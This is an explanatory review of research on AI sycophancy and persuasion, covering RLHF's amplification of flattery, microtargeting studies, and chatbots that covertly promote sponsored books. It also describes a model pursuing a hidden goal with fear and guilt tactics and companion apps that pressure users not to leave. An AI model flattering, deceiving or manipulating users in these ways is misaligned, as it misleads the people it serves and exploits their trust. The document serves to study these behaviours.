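As a conversation goes on, it could also become harder to tell whether a model is misreading the user. The researchers ran their method on eight very long transcripts from six people whom chatbots had drawn into delusions. According to GPT-4o and Gemini, though not the larger Llama model, these users' apparent need for support and companionship grew during the conversations. That need may really have grown, because a chatbot that keeps offering comfort may attract more requests for it. A model's assumption that the user wants comfort could therefore be false at the start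 and become true later.

### Agreement without much of a user model

Some sycophancy seems to require almost no picture of the user. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven open models multiple-choice exam questions together with a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B". On average, the models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time. They don't seem to have given much weight to the user's credibility, since stating the user's expertise changed the agreement rate by no more than 4.4% in any model. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the activations for beginners and experts also largely overlapped.

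Grammatical person affected agreement more than expertise did. Models agreed an average of 13.6% more with opinions phrased as "I believe" than with those phrased as "they believe". Wang and colleagues suggest that the first person makes the opinion a direct appeal from the user. This explanation requires a model to detect that the user holds the view, but not to have any other information about them.

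The seven models were small and several were already old, so current systems may not share their insensitivity to expertise. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 versions of models at different stages of training and found that they did rank sources. Even base models, which have learned only to predict text, deferred to claims in the prompt and ranked their sources in the same order as the finished assistants. However, dropping a correct answer because the user objected was largely absent from base models and present in every version that had gone through further training.

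A base model hasn't been trained to please raters, so its deference probably comes from learning that a text's assertions help predict what follows. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) similarly describes factual sycophancy as giving an unsupported assertion too much weight. On this view, the model may give the wrong answer about the Great Wall without trying to suit the user.

Research on models' internal workings also suggests that similar flattery can have several causes. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that stating an opinion and simply asking "Are you sure?" act through different attention heads, the components that move information between words. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) prompted Google's Gemma 2 in 948 situations to agree with users out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict.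 A judge given only the replies identified the prompt behind them 57.8% of the time, while linear probes on the model's activations separated the three kinds of agreement perfectly from the fourteenth layer on.

Each mode had its own instructions, so the probes might have detected little more than those instructions. The researchers also tried situations that created the pressure without any persona, and the probes still separated the modes with 96.7% accuracy. But these probes could have detected differences between the situations. The modes also describe how the model agrees, not what it believes about the user. Still, the study gives reason not to infer from a flattering reply alone that the model read the user well or badly.

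### What greater accuracy would change

Suppose the estimate from the forum posts is right, and 54% of people who ask a model about their conflicts want reassurance. If the model has only that average to go on and always gives the reply most people want, it will reassure everyone, including the 46% who want something else. If it could predict what each user wanted, it would reassure only the 54%, so better accuracy would remove almost half of the reassurance.

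The forum judged the people who wrote those posts to be in the wrong, so telling the 54% that they did nothing wrong would still be sycophantic. With an accurate user model, the flattery would go to the people most likely to welcome it. The same model could equally help an assistant comfort them and still tell them to apologise.

If a model tailors its political explanations to the user, a more accurate picture of the user's views makes it more sycophantic, because it can match those views more closely. A model can validate everyone indiscriminately without this knowledge. To repeat a particular user's mistaken belief, it needs an accurate memory of that belief, but it can avoid the mistake by treating the memory as information about the user and not about the world.

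A model may also misjudge what people are seeking while correctly predicting which replies they will rate highly. The baker can sincerely ask for a critical review and still rate praise higher. People tend to prefer replies that take their side, as the first section described, and Cheng and colleagues caution that the expectations people report may not match their actual preferences. A model that assumes the baker wants validation could therefore misread her request but still predict her rating well. Correcting that assumption would make the model more honest, but if its developers kept training it on her ratings, they might teach it to flatter her again.

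## Does knowing the person make an AI more persuasive?

An assistant trying to sell the baker a review service could use what it knows about her or arguments that work on almost anyone. Researchers can separate the two effects by giving a model information about some participants but not others. In these experiments, most of the persuasion comes from general skill, and a profile collected in advance adds little. What people say during a conversation may help a persuader more, but its effect is much harder to isolate.

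### Debates with GPT-4

The best-known evidence that personal data make an AI more persuasive comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each argued an assigned side for about ten minutes against either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

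Compared with debating a human who had no personal facts about the participant, debating GPT-4 with those facts raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2%. Without the facts, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9% over the same baseline, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Human opponents did no better with the facts than without them.

Dividing one odds ratio by the other gives the contribution of the personal facts:

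1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49

On this estimate, the facts improved GPT-4's odds by about 49%, more than its general advantage over a human. But the estimate is very uncertain. Salvi and colleagues first reported it as statistically significant (p = 0.04), then found a calculation error. Their *Author Correction* (2026) gives a p-value of 0.07 and a confidence interval from a 2.9% fall in the odds to a 127.6% rise. With 150 debates for each type of opponent, the experiment was too small to distinguish a large benefit from none. It still shows that GPT-4 with personal facts was more persuasive than a human opponent without them.

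### Messages matched to personality

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, tailored messages to personality instead of demographics. They gave early OpenAI models one-line prompts, such as a request for an iPhone ad for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic", and asked people to compare the results with ads written for the opposite personality. Among 120 participants, those who scored one standard deviation higher on extraversion rated the ad for extraverts 0.40 standard deviations more effective. A repeat with 471 people found an effect of 0.29. Matching also worked for openness, but not for agreeableness.

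People rate ads that match their personality as more effective, but the evidence that matching raises what they would pay is mixed. In one study of 192 people, participants said they would pay $33 more for the iPhone in the ad aimed at extraverts for each standard deviation higher they scored on extraversion. In a stricter test, 320 people each saw only one version of the ad. They again rated matching ads more effective, but the match had no significant effect on what they said they would pay.

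Most of these studies also compared an ad that suited the reader with one written for somebody else. If introverts dislike ads written for extraverts, matching will appear to help even if a plain ad would have worked as well.

Results for political ads are similar. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports that people rated real Facebook ads more persuasive when the ads' appeal to openness matched their own personality, in samples of 440 and 804. Telling people about the targeting does not seem to protect them. Matz and colleagues found no significant change in the matching effect when they disclosed that an AI had written the ads for particular personalities. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for pop-up warnings on political ads.

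### Comparing tailored messages with generic ones

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) compared personalized messages with a plain one. Most of the 8,587 American participants read a 200-word argument by GPT-4 on one of four political issues. Some arguments used one to nine true facts about the reader, such as age, religion and party, some used false facts, and some used none. The table shows how much more each group supported the position than people who read nothing.

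| Message | Increase in support (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Tailored to false facts | 3.12 |
| Tailored to true facts | 4.83 |
| Generic | 6.20 |

The generic message did significantly better than the falsely tailored one, and the other differences could be due to chance. Correct tailoring may therefore work better than incorrect tailoring, as the personality studies suggest, but not better than a good generic argument. Using nine facts about the reader worked no better than using one.

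In principle, personal information should never make a persuader worse, because the persuader can ignore it. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) argues on similar grounds that researchers should ask which kind of personalisation works, and by how much, instead of whether it can work. But GPT-4 was instructed to use the information, and on some issues this seems to have made its messages less persuasive. On sanctions against China, correctly tailored messages moved readers by 7.29 points, compared with 11.94 for generic ones.

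Hackenburg and Margetts offer three possible explanations. The strongest argument for a policy may be much the same for everybody. GPT-4's picture of what particular groups believe may have been inaccurate. Or it may have been accurate about a group's average view, but GPT-4 applied that view to each member as a stereotype. Each explanation would also limit what an assistant could do with the baker's age and party, since neither is much help in predicting her fear of banks.

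Matz and her co-author Jacob Teeny cautioned against reading this result as proof that AI cannot make personalised persuasion more effective. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed, and said that an advantage may well appear with future models or other methods.

### Personalisation against other sources of persuasive power

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of better information in live conversations, on a much larger scale. In the study, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to move them towards a set position. The participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

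The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. The simplest put the participant's initial rating, and their written explanation of it, into the model's prompt. The other two added nine demographic and political facts and used all this information to fine-tune the model or to help select its replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, and no method in any of the studies added more than one point. The table compares this with the effects of other changes.

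| Change | Added persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Personalising the conversation | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.94 to 3.60 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

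The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in their post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Conversations moved people by an average of 9.4 points, so personalisation accounts for roughly a twentieth of the effect.

Models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points. But many of the claims were false. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. A model can therefore mislead people effectively without knowing anything about their weaknesses.

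The researchers also trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, instead of how much raters would like it. Using it to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn made open models 2.32 points more persuasive. Since the reward model took the conversation so far into account, some of the gain may have come from fitting replies to the person. The replies it chose contained more claims, and slightly more of them were false.

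### What people reveal in conversation

Some participants in the British experiments had written down the reasons for their views. Giving these to the model in advance made it less than a point more persuasive, so the experiments don't suggest that knowing a person's reasons helps a persuader much more than knowing their demographics.

That comparison probably understates the value of knowing someone's reasons, because people in the group without personalisation could state theirs during the conversation. If the baker says she distrusts review services because a friend wasted money on one, any competent model can learn that without a profile and respond to it in its next message. The 0.43 points therefore measure only the value of having information about a person before the conversation starts.

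Conversations were about 3 to 3.6 points more persuasive than written messages, which gives a rough upper limit on what this learning adds. The true figure is probably lower, because the conversations averaged nine minutes and gave the model more room for arguments than a 200-word message. A cleaner test would give half the participants answers to their own reasons and the other half equally long answers to someone else's.

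Studies do not always find that conversation makes AI more persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message on controversial American issues. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their result contradicts smaller studies. Their evidence on this point is stronger because their study was larger and found the advantage of conversation with two different models.

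The findings on personalisation are less contradictory than they look. The clearest positive results come from studies in which people rated messages that did or did not suit their personality. The weak results mostly come from studies that measured changes of opinion and compared personalised messages with a good generic argument. The GPT-4 debates also measured opinions, but their estimate is so imprecise that the true benefit could be small.

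### Changing conspiracy beliefs

Tailored dialogue can also help people give up false beliefs. In experiments that Thomas Costello and colleagues published in 2024, GPT-4 talked with people about conspiracy theories they believed. According to *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, these conversations reduced their belief by about 21%, and the effect persisted at follow-ups ten days and two months later.

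A conspiracy theory can have many versions, so a general rebuttal may miss the one a person believes. A dialogue can address the particular claim that convinces them, which is a more promising way to use a user model than guessing from someone's age which arguments will work. However, the 21% is the effect of the whole conversation and does not show how much tailoring contributed.

People might trust a chatbot because they think it has no stake in the argument, so later studies tested whether the effect depends on how people view AI. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations worked even when participants believed the AI was human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots reduce these beliefs despite being recognised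 as AI, not because of it. These results suggest that the effect comes mostly from the content of the conversation.

The same method could presumably strengthen a false belief by answering someone's doubts about it. Whether it helps the person depends on whether the model's claims are true and would hold up if checked.

### Memory over several days

An assistant that remembers months of conversations could learn things about the baker that no questionnaire covers. The closest test so far concerns advice, not persuasion. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations, a second group's received a summary of a detailed questionnaire, and a third group's received neither.

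Participants felt closer to the chatbot as the days went by and rated it more competent, but personalisation made no difference to either trend. After the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. The memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember at that point, so its instructions to personalise may have put people off. That would fit the earlier finding that tailoring can backfire.

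Two exploratory results point the other way. In a task at the end of the study, people whose chatbot had a memory accepted somewhat more of an AI's plausible suggestions than the group without personalisation, though no more of its impossible ones. The number of personal details they disclosed also rose faster from day to day. If these results are confirmed, memory might make a chatbot more influential partly by encouraging people to tell it more. But nobody instructed the chatbot to change participants' minds, and five days is short compared with how long people use an assistant.

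### Steering what people choose

Of the uses of a user model, the baker is most likely to encounter commercial persuasion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The chatbot had no information about participants beyond what they told it. The researchers picked a fifth of the displayed books at random to be "sponsored", and afterwards asked participants whether anything had steered them and, if so, towards which books.

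| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page lists sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot lists sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot promotes sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot promotes them and hides its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books each participant named that really were sponsored, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no steering scored zero. Slightly fewer people chose a sponsored book when there were labels and a warning, but the difference was not statistically significant.

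Replacing a search page with a chatbot made little difference to how often people chose sponsored books until the researchers told the chatbot to persuade. It then used personalised appeals far more often for sponsored books than for others. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations with more of these appeals, but warnings about the other books and flat descriptions of them were more strongly associated with that choice. The models chose these tactics as each conversation went on, so the associations do not show which tactics worked.

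Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded were no more likely to do so than the rest. Between 30% and 39% of each persuasion group kept their book. When the researchers revealed the promotion and offered the swap again, that share fell by about five percentage points in each group, so most of those who had kept their book still wanted it. But keeping the book doesn't mean they approved of how the chatbot sold it. The stakes were also low, because each sponsored book was among the five closest matches to the participant's request. An assistant promoting an expensive and useless review service could do much more harm.

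Because the sponsored books were chosen at random, the experiment also left the commercial value of a user model largely untested. Salvi and colleagues point out that an advertiser who matched products to people's preferences might have stronger effects. Such matching could help customers if the products were good, or make bad products more tempting.

In the Google DeepMind study of harmful manipulation mentioned earlier, Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro's influence on decisions about public policy, investments and food supplements. The 10,101 participants came from Britain, the United States and India. Some talked to the model, which had a hidden goal, while others read cards that favoured one side. The model had no profiles of the participants, yet it generally changed their beliefs about policy and investments more than the cards did. The results for supplements were mixed, and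 in one version the cards strengthened participants' existing views more than the model did.

The researchers told the model in some conversations to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear and guilt, and in others only to pursue its goal without deceiving anyone. In the policy discussions, the model used these tactics in 30.3% of its replies when told to use them and 8.8% when not. The instruction to use them did not make the model significantly more persuasive on policy, but it did lead more people to strengthen their view on investments and to switch sides on supplements. The number of manipulative tactics therefore doesn't reliably predict how many people will change their minds.

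### Companion apps that keep people from leaving

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, and some users become deeply attached. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users described something like grief. Most companies that make these apps earn more when people stay longer, which gives the companies a reason to use that attachment.

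De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how companion apps reply when users say goodbye. They had GPT-4o play users of six popular apps, exchange four messages with a companion and then say it was leaving. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies to the goodbyes used emotional pressure, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some companions complained that the user was leaving too soon, some pleaded or hinted at a secret, and some described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies.

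The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 people, who talked to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes before saying goodbye. After a neutral farewell, participants stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 further messages. When the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. When it claimed to exist only for the user and begged them not to leave, they stayed for 42 seconds.

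People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. The hint made them curious, while the other tactics made some people angry enough to answer back. Many of those who kept writing were being polite. In a sample of conversations that continued, about three quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave. The replies are fairly plainly exploitative, because they use people's curiosity, manners or affection to override a decision they have already made, and give them little in return.

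Persuading people to stay when they say goodbye requires hardly any user model. Everyone in a group got the same message, and the companion only had to recognise the goodbye. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it does not depend on a close relationship. Pleading might depend on one, because although guilt did not explain why anyone stayed in these short experiments, it could have more influence on someone who has confided in a companion every night for a year. A companion with a detailed memory could also choose the plea most likely to work on that person. These experiments tested neither possibility.

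Customers can punish a company for such tactics only if they notice and mind them. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people one of the farewells and asked how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, the average was 70 for the pleading companion and 46 for a neutral one. It was only 43 for the companion that hinted at a secret, even though that hint had kept people talking longest.

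## How does training on human approval turn knowledge of users into flattery?

An assistant can learn to flatter users without anyone telling it to. If the people who compare its replies prefer flattery even slightly, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make flattery a habit for the assistant. The evidence broadly supports this account, but people do not always prefer more flattery, and some sycophancy appears before RLHF begins.

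### What people reward

In a study of personal conflicts published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues examined 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. They first measured how often the models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do, leaving out replies that took no clear position.

People endorsed the user's action in 39% of requests for everyday advice. The models' average was 48% higher, which appears to mean percentage points, or about 87%. The models sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

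In two of the experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the effect of the AI taking the person's side.

| Outcome | Imagined conflicts (two experiments) | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
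| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% and −21% | −10% |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts but went in the same direction. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a supportive one.

Participants nevertheless rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the AI that wrote them 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to return to it. Many described it as objective, fair or honest, and raters can't mark a reply down for flattery they haven't noticed. People trusted a reply less when they were told that an AI, rather than a person, had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

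These experiments compared support with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because Cheng and colleagues had found that people often read neutral replies as approval. The results show that people prefer support to criticism, but not that they want as much flattery as possible.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% said they would most like to keep talking to the sycophantic one. These people were more likely than those who chose another chatbot to say that their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice.

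*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with an "objective" version and two sycophantic ones. The objective version scored lowest for respect and satisfaction, but the ordinary one had the highest average scores for satisfaction and trust. In the experiment on everyday decisions described earlier, Conlon and Schwardmann found that people slightly disliked extra sycophancy, rating the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again.

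These findings fit together if approval rises with flattery up to a point and then levels off or falls. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level users like best. Training on ratings would then make a blunt model more flattering but do little to increase flattery in a model that already flatters users. People may like more flattery when they ask about their own conduct than when they ask how to forecast a company's earnings.

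### Sycophancy before RLHF

Early studies reached different conclusions about whether RLHF was responsible for flattery. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large models already agreed with users' stated opinions before RLHF, and that RLHF neither increased nor reduced this. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues examined whether human preferences could be a cause. They labelled the replies in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons, for features such as truthfulness and agreement with the user, then estimated how each feature affected the chance that people preferred a reply. Matching the user's beliefs raised that chance, even after they controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

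Yao and colleagues explain that later results on models without RLHF also conflict. One team found sycophancy in Google's largest base models, while the blogger nostalgebraist found little or none in OpenAI's. Yao and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to measurement, because whether a model changes its answer depends on both how much a user's claim influences it and how strongly it favored its original answer.

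Log-odds can measure both a model's preference for the right answer and the effect of a user's claim on that preference. If a model prefers the right answer to answer B by 2, it gives the right answer 88% of the probability it assigns to the two. If the user then says "I think the answer is B" and the lead shrinks by 1.5, the right answer still has 62%. With an initial lead of only 1, the same shift would have made the model prefer B. Further training tends to make models more certain, so a finished assistant can change its answer less often than its base model while giving the user's claim just as much weight.

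Yao and colleagues found that base models already defer to claims in a prompt, but that dropping a correct answer after an objection arises mainly in later training. Rewards for approval cannot be the only cause, because models that had only learned to imitate example replies, and had not yet been trained on preferences, also gave in more often than their base models. When an objection named another answer, most of the trained models gave up firmly held answers almost as readily as loosely held ones. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign of compliance, since a model that was weighing evidence should give up firm answers less easily.

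The preference data are also less one-sided than usually described. *From Preference Data to Personalization* re-examines HH-RLHF and two other collections of human comparisons, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. On average, the replies people preferred were only somewhat more validating than the ones they rejected. In many pairs the two replies were equally validating, and the largest differences often occurred where the user deserved agreement. The researchers conclude that such data encourage agreement in some cases, depending on the subject, the user and the instructions to raters, but do not uniformly teach flattery.

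Some reward models trained on human comparisons strongly favour agreement with the user. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five public reward models on questions they had scored correctly, this time adding a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The models switched to the user's answer between 21.9% and 55.3% of the time on a broad set of exam questions, and between 25.2% and 86.9% of the time on school mathematics. The researchers tried to remove the direction in each model's activations that separates agreement from disagreement, with inconsistent results. This cut one model's switching rate on one set of questions from 36.5% to 16.0%, but raised another's on the mathematics questions from 75.6% to 88.7%.

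### How optimisation amplifies a small preference

A modest bias in a reward model can have a large effect on the assistant. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive the size and direction of this effect in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They treat RLHF as maximizing reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, divided by a number β. A larger β reduces the penalty, so training favours high rewards more strongly.

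Let π_base(y | x) be the probability that the starting model gives reply y to message x, and let r(x, y) be that reply's reward. If training solves the trade-off exactly, the new probability is

π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · e^(βr(x, y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's replies. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore keeps the starting model's replies but changes how common each one is.

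Suppose the baker tells an assistant that her street will bring 200 customers a day, which is false. The starting model endorses this belief 30% of the time and corrects it 70% of the time. The reward model gives an endorsement 1 and a correction 0.5, and β is 2. Before dividing by Z, the weights are

- endorsement: 0.3 × e² ≈ 2.22
- correction: 0.7 × e¹ ≈ 1.90

The trained model endorses her belief about 54% of the time (2.22 / (2.22 + 1.90)). If the rewards were swapped, training would instead reduce how often it endorses her belief, from 30% to about 14%.

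In this example, training multiplies the odds of endorsement by e^(β × reward gap), or about 2.7. A model that endorses the false belief 1% of the time before training therefore endorses it about 3% of the time afterward. The same biased reward increases endorsement much less when the starting model strongly favors the truth.

For any set of replies, Shapira and colleagues prove that

change in endorsement rate = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

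where A is 1 for an endorsement and 0 for a correction. The covariance, taken over the starting model's replies, is positive if endorsements tend to have larger weights than corrections. It equals p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀), where p is the starting endorsement rate and m₁ and m₀ are the average values of e^(βr) for endorsements and corrections. In the baker's case this gives 0.3 × 0.7 × (7.39 − 2.72) / 4.12, or about 0.24, which is the rise from 30% to 54%. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the starting model is evenly split.

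When β is small, the change is approximately

β · p(1 − p) · (average reward for endorsing − average reward for correcting)

Light training increases sycophancy when endorsing the user's view scores higher on average than correcting it. Under stronger training, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, nine in ten endorsements score 0.2, and the tenth scores 2. Endorsements then average only 0.38. With training strength β at 0.5, the endorsement rate falls from 30% to 29.7%. With β at 2, it rises to 52%, because training weights responses exponentially by score. A developer who checked only average rewards would miss this increase.

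A reward model can also change what users see without further training of the language model. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N replies and the system sends the one with the highest reward. If every endorsement outscores every correction, the baker gets a correction only when all N replies are corrections. For the model that starts with a 30% chance of endorsement, the chance becomes 1 − 0.7^N, which is 76% with four replies and 99.7% with 16. For the model that starts at 1%, 16 replies raise the chance to about 15%. Only the ranking matters, so a small reward gap has the same effect as a large one. The general formula for the change is N · Cov(A, U^(N−1)), where U is the share of the starting model's replies that score no higher than the reply in question.

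### How raters' preferences enter the reward

A fairly mild preference among raters is enough to produce a reward gap of 0.5. Shapira and colleagues consider pairs of replies in which one endorses the user's false belief and the other corrects it. For each pair, they take the log-odds that a rater picks the endorsement, then average over all such pairs. This average equals the average reward gap if the reward model's formula fits the raters' choices and there is unlimited data. If raters choose the endorsement 62% of the time in every pair, the log-odds are about 0.5, the gap in the baker's example.

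Raters can choose endorsements more often than corrections and still produce a reward that favours correction. Suppose they prefer the endorsement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, which contains an outstanding correction. They choose endorsements 54% of the time overall, but the log-odds of choosing an endorsement average about −0.09, which favours correction. One very persuasive correction can outweigh many slightly pleasing endorsements, so developers have a reason to include good corrections among the replies they ask people to compare.

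Raters might favour agreement because a reply that takes the user's side can seem kinder, even to a rater who doesn't share the user's belief. They might also favour it because they hold the same false belief and, like the boss in the yes-man model, judge the answer by their own opinion. This second reason should matter more when the person who asked the question also rates the reply. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training on users' own ratings produces more sycophantic models than training on ratings by independent people, but they have not tested this.

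### Testing the prediction

The researchers tested how often reward models favour false beliefs, using factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the user's answer and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the endorsements had a higher average score than the corrections. The share was slightly higher when the user instead challenged the model's own answer with "Are you sure?"

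These reward models therefore favoured the correction on most questions. The theory predicts that stronger selection will make a model more sycophantic on the 30% to 40% of questions where endorsement scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest. Shapira and colleagues tested this with best-of-N selection, using a different model from the one that had supplied the original 128 replies. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the first group of questions and fell on the second.

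The model was also more sycophantic overall after RLHF than before. This can happen even if correcting the user earns more reward on most questions, because the size of the change on each question depends on the reward gap and on how undecided the model was initially. The best-of-N comparison is stronger evidence for the mechanism, since the researchers could vary the selection pressure and keep everything else the same.

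### Where the user model enters

The bias in this theory favours whichever side of a question the user seems to be on, so raters can reward a model for agreeing with users on either side. A model can earn that reward only if it can tell what the user believes.

Suppose users split evenly over a disputed claim and do not say which side they are on. A model that cannot tell them apart will agree with half of them on average. If it can predict a user's view correctly 80% of the time, it can agree with 80% of them. Training on approval therefore rewards a model for using any information it has about the user, including hints in tone and notes from earlier conversations. Shapira and colleagues include such implied views in their definition, giving the example of a user who asks why "so-called experts" lie about climate change.

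The reward model needs the same information, because it can't score agreement higher without information about what the user thinks. In the experiments, the user stated the wrong answer openly, so neither model had to infer it. The experiments therefore support the general mechanism but do not show how far RLHF teaches models to exploit beliefs they have to infer. The study of US students described earlier suggests that finished models do use such inferences, because more accurate inferences about a student's politics went with more slanted explanations. It did not examine whether RLHF caused this.

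Much flattery needs little knowledge of the user. If raters reward it, training can make the assistant flatter everyone more often. With a better model of the user, the assistant can also add praise that suits the baker in particular.

### Penalising agreement

Developers could correct the reward by subtracting a penalty λ from replies that endorse a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy on a given message:

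λ = max(0, (1/β) · ln(m₁ / m₀))

In the baker's example, λ is 0.5, and the penalty exactly cancels the advantage of endorsement, so the rate stays at 30%. In the example with a few high-scoring endorsements, λ is 0.46, even though endorsements score less than corrections on average. The researchers prove that, of all the models no more sycophantic than the starting one, the penalty yields the one closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. The penalty should therefore interfere as little as possible with whatever else RLHF teaches.

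Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that works on average, because calculating a separate one for every message would be impractical. In earlier experiments, Papadatos and Freedman found that subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward makes best-of-N selection less sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues have not tested whether their smaller correction preserves more of the benefits of RLHF.

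The penalty requires a detector that can recognise agreement, and agreement is hard to recognise when a reply supports the user only through what it emphasises or leaves out. A model under training may also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Developers also have to know which of the user's beliefs are false, or they will penalise agreement with true ones. They can look up the capital of France but may not know how many customers the baker's street will bring. The penalty also doesn't remove the sycophancy the model had before training.

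### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the best-known case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in April 2025 and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

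OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

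Suppose, as an invented example, that the main signal scores corrections 0.5 higher than endorsements, while the thumbs signal scores endorsements 1 point higher. If the thumbs signal makes up 20% of the combined reward, correction still has an advantage of 0.2. With β at 2, training then lowers the endorsement rate from 30% to about 22%. If the thumbs signal makes up half of the reward, endorsement has an advantage of 0.25, and its rate rises from 30% to about 41%. The difference comes entirely from the weighting, because each signal scores answers the same way in both cases.

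Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also come from the person who asked the question, which Shapira and colleagues suspect makes models more sycophantic. Users usually give these ratings soon after reading a reply, before finding out whether the advice was any good. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

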